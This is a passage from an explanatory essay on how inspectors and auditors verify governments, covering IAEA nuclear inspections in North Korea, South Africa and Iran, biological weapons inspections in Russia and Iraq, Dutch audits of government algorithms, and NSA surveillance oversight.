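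Inspectors can also visit any building on a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. With this power, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the buildings next door. Elsewhere in the country, they can follow up questions about the state's declaration and take environmental samples. But they still need a reason to visit, and the state can hide sensitive information unrelated to the question.

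For a state with only the basic agreement, the most the Agency can conclude each year is that "declared" nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state with the Protocol in force, it can conclude that "all" nuclear material remained in peaceful use, if it has enough evidence. The first conclusion covers whether the state's declarations are correct, and the second also covers whether they are complete. More than 140 states have the Protocol in force, but a state planning a secret programme can decline to sign.

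### North Korea: plutonium with the wrong age

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a weapon, from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste at Yongbyon, north of the capital, and used them to work out when the separation had taken place. Plutonium always contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into another element, americium-241, every 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the clock starts again from zero. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

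2^(t/14.3) − 1

One year after separation, there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in one operation, every sample should have given roughly the same date. The samples instead indicated at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium and the waste also did not match, which suggested there was more of both somewhere.

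The inspectors used the items that North Korea had declared to show that it had left others out. Their method could date the operations but not measure how much plutonium each had produced. Some American estimates were as high as one or two bombs' worth.

The inspectors asked to visit two sites that looked in satellite photographs like stores for the missing waste. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. In February 1993, the Agency demanded a special inspection, and in March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal that June but still kept the inspectors out of the two sites. In 1994, it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting the inspectors record where each rod had been, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium it could have made.

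### South Africa: reconstructing a finished programme

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn, it declared a stock of highly enriched uranium without mentioning that some of it had come out of bombs. Its safeguards agreement required it to declare the material it had but not how it had used that material, so the declaration could be complete without revealing the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed them to parliament in March 1993.

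The inspectors had to establish that South Africa had not kept any uranium back. It had run an enrichment plant for more than a decade without outside inspection. They went back through the operating records and compared the uranium fed into the plant with the enriched product and waste that came out. At first, it seemed the plant could have produced more enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. After the inspectors studied the records further, including those from periods when the plant had broken down, the figures were consistent.

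After de Klerk's announcement, the government invited inspectors to go anywhere they wished. The inspectors interviewed former staff, checked the records of the dismantling against the uranium, and visited the shafts that South Africa had drilled for a nuclear test. They found no sign that anything was missing.

The inspectors could not have proved that every kilogram was there. Old measurements of waste are imprecise, for the same reason that plutonium balances are, and South Africa had already destroyed many of the bomb programme's documents. But a government hiding one bomb's worth would have taken a large risk by letting inspectors question the people who had made it. South Africa's openness gave the inspectors many more chances to catch a lie than they had in Iraq or North Korea, though they still needed the accounting.

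### Iran before June 2025

Iran had more inspections than almost any other country. Before the first Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025, inspectors were in its facilities nearly every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

The inspectors therefore knew Iran's declared stock in detail. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. The inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg. At 60%, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10 to 11 significant quantities if Iran enriched it further.

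Inspectors were much less sure that Iran had declared everything. An opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence agencies already knew about a second site, Fordow, when Iran admitted to it in 2009. The Agency has been running its second major investigation into undeclared work since 2019, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared.

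In May 2025, the Agency set out its evidence about four such places. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* treats it as clear evidence that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement in the past, but not as evidence of a current secret programme. The lack of such evidence was only mildly reassuring, because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Inspectors had since also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, so they did not know how many Iran had. The IAEA states that without the Protocol it cannot give "credible assurance" that Iran has no undeclared material or activities.

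Iran had also gone back to the old rule on reporting new facilities. It did not tell the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan until June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it on the day the bombing started. They cancelled the visit and still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

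### What the inspectors lost

The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and soon withdrew its staff. Iran had told the Agency that it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and would explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Iran has still not said what happened to the highly enriched uranium.

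Some inspections resumed for a while. IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had missed. The day after the report, the Agency's board demanded that Iran account for the uranium, and Iran cancelled the inspection agreement the two sides had reached in Cairo in September. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

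In the latest report, dated 13 November 2026, director general Rafael Grossi writes that the Agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" (quoted in The Business Times). Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a condensed Persian version, correctly stresses that this does not prove Iran has diverted anything. The Agency cannot tell either way. But an audited party that withholds the evidence should not get the benefit of the doubt.

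Satellite images are a poor substitute for access. The IAEA has seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored highly enriched uranium, but the images do not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

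Even if Iran readmitted the inspectors, they could not simply resume their earlier work. If they found 300 kg of the 60% uranium, the equation would give 141 kg as unaccounted for, enough for about three nuclear weapons. Some of that might be under rubble or scattered by an explosion, and nobody measured how much the bombing destroyed. The inspectors would have to dig, take samples and question staff, as they did in South Africa, and would need a similar degree of cooperation.

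### Who acts on the finding?

The Agency can't punish a state. Its 35-country board can find that a state has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

In Iraq, enforcement made detection possible. The country had lost a war and was under sanctions, so inspectors could insist on access and destroy the equipment they found. In North Korea, inspectors discovered within months, in 1992, that the country's declaration was false, and the IAEA board reported it to the UN Security Council in April 1993. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994, and inspectors monitored the freeze until December 2002, when North Korea removed their seals, disabled their cameras and expelled them. It tested a bomb in 2006.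 Better samples would not have prevented the test, because the inspectors already knew the declaration was false.

Iran's case has now reached the same point. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against and can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, calls the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The referral may still matter as a formal record that other governments can cite to justify their own sanctions.

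The United States and Israel have tried to stop the programme by force. The board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran then turned against the Agency and accused Grossi of partiality. The timing gave Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to treat inspections as preparation for air strikes. It does not show that the finding caused the attack, since the United States and Israel had opposed the programme for years.

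*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The strikes probably set the programme back much further than a Council resolution would have. They also ended the near-daily inspections of the uranium, the part of the programme that is easiest to move and hide.

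Iran now says that it cannot discuss inspections while President Trump threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, which it says could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran's argument has some merit, because a report on where the uranium is would also show where to strike. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran has kept inspectors out of a research reactor in Tehran that the June 2025 strikes did not hit, although it lets them into Bushehr despite the same threats. The Agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

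Grossi has proposed a gradual return, perhaps based on a revised version of the Cairo agreement. A quicker solution briefly seemed possible. According to Tabnak, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 under which a final deal would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it inside Iran under the Agency's supervision. Inspectors would first have had to find and measure the uranium, and diluting it would have made it much less useful for a bomb. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

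## Biological weapons inspections: the Soviet Union and Iraq

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but biological inspectors have no comparable material to measure. Anthrax is a bacterium, and anyone with a vial of it can grow thousands of litres in a fermenter, the kind of tank also used to make vaccines, beer and animal feed. A state can therefore destroy its whole stock before inspectors arrive and grow another after they leave. In 1995, UN inspectors were monitoring 79 sites in Iraq for biological weapons work, and 13 of them were breweries, distilleries and dairies, according to the *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) from UNSCOM, the commission the UN set up to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War.

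The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Between those dates, it founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that developed biological weapons.

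### Sverdlovsk and the first defector

In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. People can catch anthrax from meat, and some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, but no outsider could check it for more than a decade.

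President Boris Yeltsin eventually admitted that an accident at the laboratory had caused the outbreak, as the Jamestown Foundation reports. Scientists who visited the city in the early 1990s found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Tissue samples that local doctors had saved from the victims contained anthrax, although a Russian environmentalist, Lev Fedorov, later claimed that the agent was something new and not anthrax.

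Western intelligence agencies gathered more evidence during the 1980s, but their governments did not confront Moscow about the whole programme until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in late 1989. Pasechnik had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. President George Bush and Margaret Thatcher took his information to Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1990 invited American and British experts to visit.

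David Kelly, a microbiologist, was the only person to take part in all the visits that followed. He described them in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research group. Kelly worked for the British government, one of the accusers, and readers cannot compare his account with the teams' own reports, which were still classified when he wrote.

### What the hosts denied

The two sides first had to negotiate which sites the team would see, for how long, and which vaccinations its members needed. The negotiations gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991, the team visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well.

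At Obolensk, the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, saying the rooms were under quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, which had been eradicated more than ten years earlier, but senior officials contradicted them. Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad had chambers for testing how explosions disperse germs through the air, which the hosts said were for agricultural projects. They also said the institute's enclosed milling machines, which can grind dried bacteria finely enough to inhale, were for grinding salt.

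None of these explanations was convincing, but the visitors had few ways to disprove them. They could not examine documents, and the two sides argued about whether the visitors could take samples. They knew what the machines were for mainly because Pasechnik had told them.

The Soviet Union insisted on return visits, and in December 1991 a Soviet team went to four American sites. Three had belonged to the weapons programme that the United States abandoned in 1969. The team found derelict bunkers and filling lines, and claimed that the Americans were keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, was on the team. He defected to the United States the following year, changed his name to Ken Alibek, and confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived the Western visitors.

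### The Trilateral visits

In a joint statement with Britain and the United States in September 1992, Russia said it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programmes, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. It also agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with "unlimited access", sampling and interviews, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. A working group would discuss military sites.

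The first test was an inquiry Yeltsin had ordered into the Leningrad institute. The Russian academics in charge watched while the American and British observers asked the questions, and then concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong.

A further agreement in May 1993 limited sampling and recording to protect commercial secrets. It also introduced managed access, which lets hosts cover or close off things they consider sensitive. The visiting team could choose only four sites in the first round, and the Russians defined a site by its legal owner. Other suspect organisations shared the grounds at two of the factories, Berdsk and Omutninsk, so the team could enter those organisations' buildings only by giving up a visit elsewhere.

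The visits took place in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of the four sites, the team saw signs of weapons work since 1975, including test chambers, space for equipment to fill weapons, and large production lines in buildings strengthened against attack. The safety barriers were also far stronger than the sites' current work required. Kelly thought this confirmed what Pasechnik and the intelligence agencies had said, but he conceded that there was no "smoking gun".

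Russian teams then visited two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, an American government laboratory for animal diseases, and Evans Medical, a vaccine company in Liverpool. Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it let the Russians in. One of the Pfizer sites had been a wartime anthrax plant, but its equipment plainly dated from the 1940s. Evans Medical handled the visit easily with help from government advisers and showed that it had done nothing wrong.

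The process ended without a formal decision. Russia wanted visits limited to two days, with objectives that both sides had agreed in advance. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their past programmes, but the account Russia gave in October 1994 fell far short of what they expected. Russia never let the British and Americans into its military laboratories. The two governments also had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. In April 1996, the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply.

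The visits did help get some equipment at Obolensk dismantled. Biopreparat also converted other plants to civilian work, but this was partly because it was short of money. Many of its senior directors kept their jobs. Kelly concluded in his chapter for VERTIC that only a full account of past and present work could settle the doubts about Russia, which still denies having a biological weapons programme.

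### Iraq: nothing in the samples

The inspectors had much more power in Iraq. Under an agreement of May 1991, they could go anywhere without notice, interview people, copy records and take samples, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor. Even so, they failed for four years to prove that Iraq had produced biological weapons.

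UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) describes how Iraq cleaned its production sites before the first biological inspectors arrived. Staff removed documents, rearranged equipment, renovated buildings and prepared cover stories. Iraq admitted only to a small research programme.

Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, was in the desert west of Baghdad. Iraq said the plant was for making animal feed. In September 1991, inspectors noticed the air defences, the bunkers and the distance between the buildings, but their samples tested negative. They also assumed that the safety barriers, unlike the strong ones that had raised suspicion in Russia, were too weak for work with dangerous bacteria. Iraq later said that Al Hakam had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990 alone.

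The inspectors also visited a vaccine plant where Iraq had made botulinum toxin, and judged it legitimate because nobody had altered its original design. Governments passed on intelligence about other suspected sites, but none of the sites inspectors checked had been part of the programme. In October 1991, inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs built to carry biological agents, without realising what the black stripes on some of them meant.

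### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

According to FAS, UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew in autumn 1994 and tried to account for the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired. Growth medium is the nutrient mixture that bacteria feed on, and hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. The inspectors could not measure how much anthrax Iraq had grown, but they could ask what had happened to the growth medium.

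UNSCOM (1995) set out the figures in April. In 1988, an Iraqi state importer had bought nearly 39,000 kg of growth medium. Iraq's own declarations put hospital use at less than 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted its hospitals for at least

39,000 / 200 = 195 years

The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four to five years, and the hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kg in that time. The other 38,000 kg had no plausible medical purpose.

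The packaging was also wrong for hospital use. Medium spoils quickly once someone opens the container, so hospital laboratories normally buy it in packs of up to 1 kg. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg. It called the purchase a one-off mistake, but the inspectors had evidence of more purchases in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had kept buying its usual small packs during this time.

The inspectors found about 22 tonnes in storage, leaving 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent this to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it and the paperwork after the Gulf War. Yet it had sent none to Baghdad or other places without riots, and it had not replaced the lost supplies, although it had plenty left. At the declared rate of use, the 17 tonnes would have lasted the whole country 85 years. Iraq produced delivery documents but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

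Iraq could offer an innocent explanation for almost anything the inspectors saw at Al Hakam. When they asked for one building's ventilation plan, Iraq said that page had been lost. It had less control over purchase records because foreign companies had copies. According to UNMOVIC (2003), former suppliers provided information about the growth medium and the equipment. A potential supplier also confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains particularly suited to weapons, although Iraq denied trying to.

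### The admissions of 1995

On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive programme, but denied putting them into weapons. UNMOVIC attributes the admission to pressure from inspectors, who were investigating Iraq's growth medium, among other things. Sanctions made that pressure effective. In May, deputy prime minister Tariq Aziz had said that Iraq would address the biological question if it saw a prospect of the oil embargo ending. Without the embargo, Iraq could probably have left the 17 tonnes of growth medium unexplained for much longer.

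On 7 August, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left for Jordan. Ten days later, Iraq admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. (UNMOVIC later gave the number of bombs as 157.) Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding the information. UNSCOM's chairman had not yet met him, so the fear of what he might reveal was apparently enough to prompt the admission.

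Five weeks before Kamel defected, Iraq had already admitted producing the agents, although he often gets the credit for exposing the programme. The accounting established that Iraq's declaration was false, and Kamel's defection led Iraq to reveal the weapons, other production sites and a large cache of documents. Pasechnik had helped in a different way, by telling inspectors where to go and what they were looking at. Defectors can also lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied on an Iraqi informant known as Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories and later admitted he had made them up.

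Purchase records are also seriously limited because they can show that a state made something, but not that it still has it. UNSCOM (1999) reported that it still could not balance Iraq's biological accounts, and the missing material became part of the American and British case for war. According to UNMOVIC's 2005 account, Iraq appears to have destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991, but it did so secretly and kept too few records to prove it. Although the inspectors were right to reject Iraq's accounts, the governments that treated the missing material as an existing stockpile were wrong.

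### The protocol the United States rejected

While UNSCOM was investigating Iraq, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to give the treaty its own checks. By 2001, they had a draft under which states would declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to them, and could request investigations of suspected violations. In July, the United States rejected the draft. Few states had expected it to reject the negotiations as well, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002).

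American officials argued that the protocol would catch few cheats and create false confidence. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said in 2002 that such arrangements "actually increase the spectre of biological warfare". The Biopreparat visits partly support him, because trained teams with detailed information from a defector still found no conclusive proof, and routine visitors would usually have known much less. Kelly himself doubted that any existing procedure could show whether Russia had given up its weapons.

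The second American objection was that inspectors might learn commercial and defence secrets. Kelly thought the industry's reaction to the Pfizer visits contributed to the rejection, although he considered those visits unlikely to have harmed the company. Evans Medical's experience also suggests that a well-prepared company can protect its secrets. Defence secrets may have mattered more. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed secret American research on defences against germ weapons, and diplomats told the analyst Jenni Rissanen that the United States had left this research out of its annual declarations under the Convention.

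Supporters of the protocol thought it would be useful even if it missed some violations. Each declaration and visit would force a cheating state to maintain another cover story that a supplier or an employee could contradict. Investigations would also let other states follow up a defector's information without waiting for an invitation. Britain and the United States had to wait for one in 1990. Rissanen argues in VERTIC's yearbook that a working system would leave less room for loose accusations, since members could investigate them.

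The United States instead proposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks, with the accused state controlling the area under investigation. This might have helped at Sverdlovsk but would not have covered Al Hakam, where there was no outbreak to investigate. The Americans had a strong case that a visit that found nothing would prove little, but their alternative would have given inspectors even less access. Britain had sent its experts on the same visits to Russia and still helped negotiate the protocol.

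### Back on the agenda

The members did not return to verification in earnest until 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the Convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over that decision, said it broke "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to CBW Events (2026). Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven subjects. The old negotiations could still formally resume, because the decision to create the group was "without prejudice" to their mandate, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

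The group held its second-to-last session before the Convention's 2027 review conference in August 2026, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Its last is due in Geneva on 7–11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Verification is "perhaps the most contentious issue", CBW Events reports, but there is a consensus that the 2027 conference should set up a further working group on compliance and verification. States that joined that group would not have to let inspectors in.

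## Governments audited at home: Dutch algorithms and American surveillance

Foreign inspectors can usually enter a country only if its government agrees. A government's own auditors may have a legal right to its records, but the government can sometimes limit what they see or fire them. In the Netherlands, state auditors have examined the algorithms the government uses on its citizens and published the results. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, counted its own violations in secret until a leak revealed the total.

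### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit checks the central government's spending and policies and reports to parliament. It chooses what to audit, according to its *Position and powers*. The *Government Accounts Act 2016* lets it inspect any central government record it considers necessary and requires it to audit secret spending. It must keep confidential findings out of its public reports but can send them to parliament in confidence. The Supreme Court, not the government, has the power to dismiss its members.

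The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote some and published them with *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The Court based them on existing laws and standards and phrased them as more than 50 questions, including whether the agency has set a goal for the algorithm, whether it has checked for bias, and who can change the code.

The Netherlands Court of Audit first applied them in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose algorithms that could greatly affect people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to be using badly. They ranged from a simple program that finds the addresses of speeding drivers to a learning system that the police used to forecast crime. Because the Court looked for risky cases, the results cannot be generalised to all government algorithms.

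Three of the nine, all technically simple, met the requirements: the one for traffic fines, one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, and one that helps municipalities check welfare payments. The agencies behind the other six did not know whether only authorized staff could see the data or change the algorithm. Most of the nine agencies had not checked for bias. The police had also collected data on nationality that their forecasts did not use, and had not assessed the risks to privacy.

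The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), explains how the Court reached these verdicts. It asked each agency to describe and document how it had limited each risk, and interviewed staff. At least two auditors scored the evidence, and the agency could comment before the score became final. This is a good way to find missing safeguards, because an agency that has never checked for bias cannot document a check. But the Court did not measure whether an algorithm treated some groups worse than others, and said only that it could not rule this out.

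The Court also audited only algorithms in current use. One of its first choices was a model that selected benefit applications for manual checks, but the Court left it out because the tax authority had stopped using it in July 2020, after seven years. The privacy regulator had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Such an audit can prevent further harm, but it cannot reveal what a discontinued algorithm did.

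Despite its strong legal rights, the Court could not fully examine every algorithm. The agency responsible for identity documents had hired a company to build and manage software that checks passport photographs. The contract was so vague that neither the agency nor the Court knew which features of a photograph the software used. If the software rejected more photographs of people from one ethnic group, nobody in government could have explained why. The Act allows the Court to audit a supplier of public services if the state has reserved that right, so a government that buys AI needs to include access for auditors in the contract.

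### What the agencies did next

Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for digital government, asked department officials whether the six algorithms were safe to keep using while the agencies fixed them. The officials said they were. Van Huffelen (2022) promised to discuss the Netherlands Court of Audit's findings with each agency. Several agencies rejected some of the conclusions, and the Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

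The police had one good objection, which the justice minister raised in answers to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house. The Court had judged the police against the general privacy law, although a separate law covers police data. The minister could not say whether the right law would have produced a different result. The objection does not affect the finding on bias. The Court was concerned that the system would predict more crime in neighbourhoods the police had watched more closely in the past. The minister told parliament that the crime history came mainly from reports by the public, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, since people in some areas may report more crime than people in others.

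The police kept using the system for another three and a half years. They stopped in December 2025 because "there were no clear goals or measurable success criteria", according to NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS*. The first question in the Court's framework is whether an algorithm has a goal. *Vragen van het lid El Abassi* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026) records that the police did not announce the decision, and that a member of parliament questioned the minister after a newspaper found out. The Court can't order an agency to stop using an algorithm, so it depends on parliament and ministers to act on its reports.

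The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) now audits about three algorithms a year, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The agencies know in advance which algorithms it has chosen. For its audit of the 2025 accounts, the Court announced that it would examine algorithms at Customs and, again, at the police.

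*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, a report by the Algemene Rekenkamer (the Netherlands Court of Audit), describes a 2024 survey of 70 government organisations. They were using or had tested 433 AI systems, and had not properly assessed the risks of about half. At three a year, the Court will never audit them all. Only 5% of the systems were in the public register, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), so an auditor who relied on the register would have missed about 410. The survey is much more complete, but it would still miss any system that an organisation did not mention.

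### The NSA counts its own violations

In August 2013, *The Washington Post* published an internal NSA audit that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. For the year to March 2012, the audit counted 2,776 incidents in which the agency broke rules that protect the privacy of people in the United States. Some were typing mistakes, but others were more serious, such as keeping 3,032 files that a court had ordered the agency to destroy. The audit covered only the headquarters at Fort Meade and other offices near Washington, so the total for the whole agency was probably higher.

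The NSA replied that nearly all the violations were unintentional and that its own checks had found them. Many involved foreigners whose phones it was lawfully monitoring abroad. When they travelled to the United States, different rules applied, and the agency did not always notice immediately. John DeLong, its director of compliance, also compared the roughly 100 mistaken database searches the audit found in a quarter with the about 20 million searches analysts made each month, which works out to about one known error in every 600,000 searches.

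The NSA's careful count of its mistakes suggests that it wasn't trying to hide them. But the accuracy of the error rate depends on how many mistakes the checks caught. If they caught one in 100, the true rate would be one in 6,000. An outsider could have tested this with a random sample of searches from the logs, but only the NSA and other parts of the executive branch could draw one.

The checks missed some deliberate abuse. In September 2013, the NSA's inspector general told Congress of 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had intentionally misused surveillance, sometimes to spy on romantic partners. Several cases came to light because the employee confessed.

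The NSA held the logs, decided what counted as an incident and wrote the reports. Its guidelines told staff that picking up an American's communications while lawfully targeting a foreigner was not a violation and that they did not have to report it. In 2008, the agency intercepted a large number of calls from Washington because a programming error confused the city's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20. The internal review of this error did not go to the agency's oversight staff. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the intelligence committee, had not seen the NSA's 2012 audit until the Washington Post asked her about it.

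The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is supposed to provide an outside check. It approves surveillance in secret and usually hears only from the government. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told the *Post* that the court had no capacity to investigate violations itself and was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information that is provided".

Walton knew this from experience. From 2006, his court had let the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls, on condition that it searched them only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The agency compared new records each day with an alert list, and it had told the court that every number on the list met this condition. In January 2009, after a briefing at the NSA, Justice Department lawyers discovered that this was untrue. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers had passed the test. Walton then made the agency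 ask for his court's approval before each search, except in emergencies. The court acted quickly once it knew about the violation, but the violation had gone on for more than two years by then.

The court can also make the government collect better evidence. In 2011, the government admitted that the NSA was picking up some emails between people who were all in the United States. Judge John Bates wanted to know how many, so the agency had analysts read a random sample of about 50,000 internet transactions. This gave Bates a useful estimate of up to 56,000 purely domestic communications collected a year, although it relied on the NSA's own sampling and reading. He ruled that the way the agency handled some of this material was unlawful.

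### Dismissing the auditors

Most large American departments have an inspector general, who audits the department from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. The president can dismiss inspectors general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons for each dismissal. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the one at the Pentagon, by email with immediate effect. The emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason.

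The administration argued that the Constitution gives the president control of the executive branch, so Congress can't require him to wait before dismissing an official or to give his reasons. This is a serious argument, since inspectors general work for departments the president runs. The objection is that the law still lets him dismiss them and only gives Congress time to ask whether he is removing an auditor who has found something embarrassing.

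Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice requirement therefore gives inspectors general little protection, and those who saw this happen have a reason to be cautious even if nobody pressures them.

The dismissals did not end critical audits. In December 2025, the Pentagon inspector general's office reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put troops at risk by sending details of a planned attack in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth refused to be interviewed and supplied only some of the messages. The investigators used the text published by *The Atlantic*, which they had only because someone had mistakenly added the magazine's editor to the chat.

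Trump also dismissed the three Democrats among the four serving members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect people's rights. That left one Republican on a five-seat board that needs three members to make formal decisions. Two of the dismissed members sued in the federal district court in Washington, and the case went to Judge Walton, whose term on the surveillance court had ended in 2014.

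The government pointed out that the law creating the board does not restrict dismissals, and argued that the president's constitutional powers would override any restriction. The former members replied that Congress had made the board independent in 2007, that it only investigates and advises, and that it could not do this properly if the president could dismiss its members for criticising him. In May 2025, Walton agreed with them. The next day, the Supreme Court let Trump keep dismissed members of two other agencies out of office while their cases continued, partly because those agencies exercise executive power, a reason that applies less clearly to a board that cannot give orders. An appeals court suspended Walton's ruling in July.

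### Who can audit military and intelligence AI?

Several American bodies have staff with the necessary security clearances, but each has a gap in its legal powers. Inspectors general at the Pentagon, the NSA and the CIA have the broadest access. But the defense secretary can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, although Congress must be told. The CIA's director has a similar power.

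The Government Accountability Office, which tested commercial chatbots in 2026 by posing as an ordinary customer, regularly audits the Pentagon. In 2022 it reported that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects, excluding classified ones. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. Intelligence agencies have resisted the office's audits for decades. Justice Department lawyers sided with the agencies in 1988, arguing that Congress had given this work to its intelligence committees. Those committees have a right to be told about intelligence activities, but they may not know what to ask for, as Feinstein discovered.

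The surveillance court sees an AI system only if the system affects surveillance that the court has to approve. No court routinely reviews software that helps the military choose targets. The privacy board can examine AI used against terrorism but has no general authority over weapons. In May 2025, after the dismissals, its staff published a report on facial recognition at airports.

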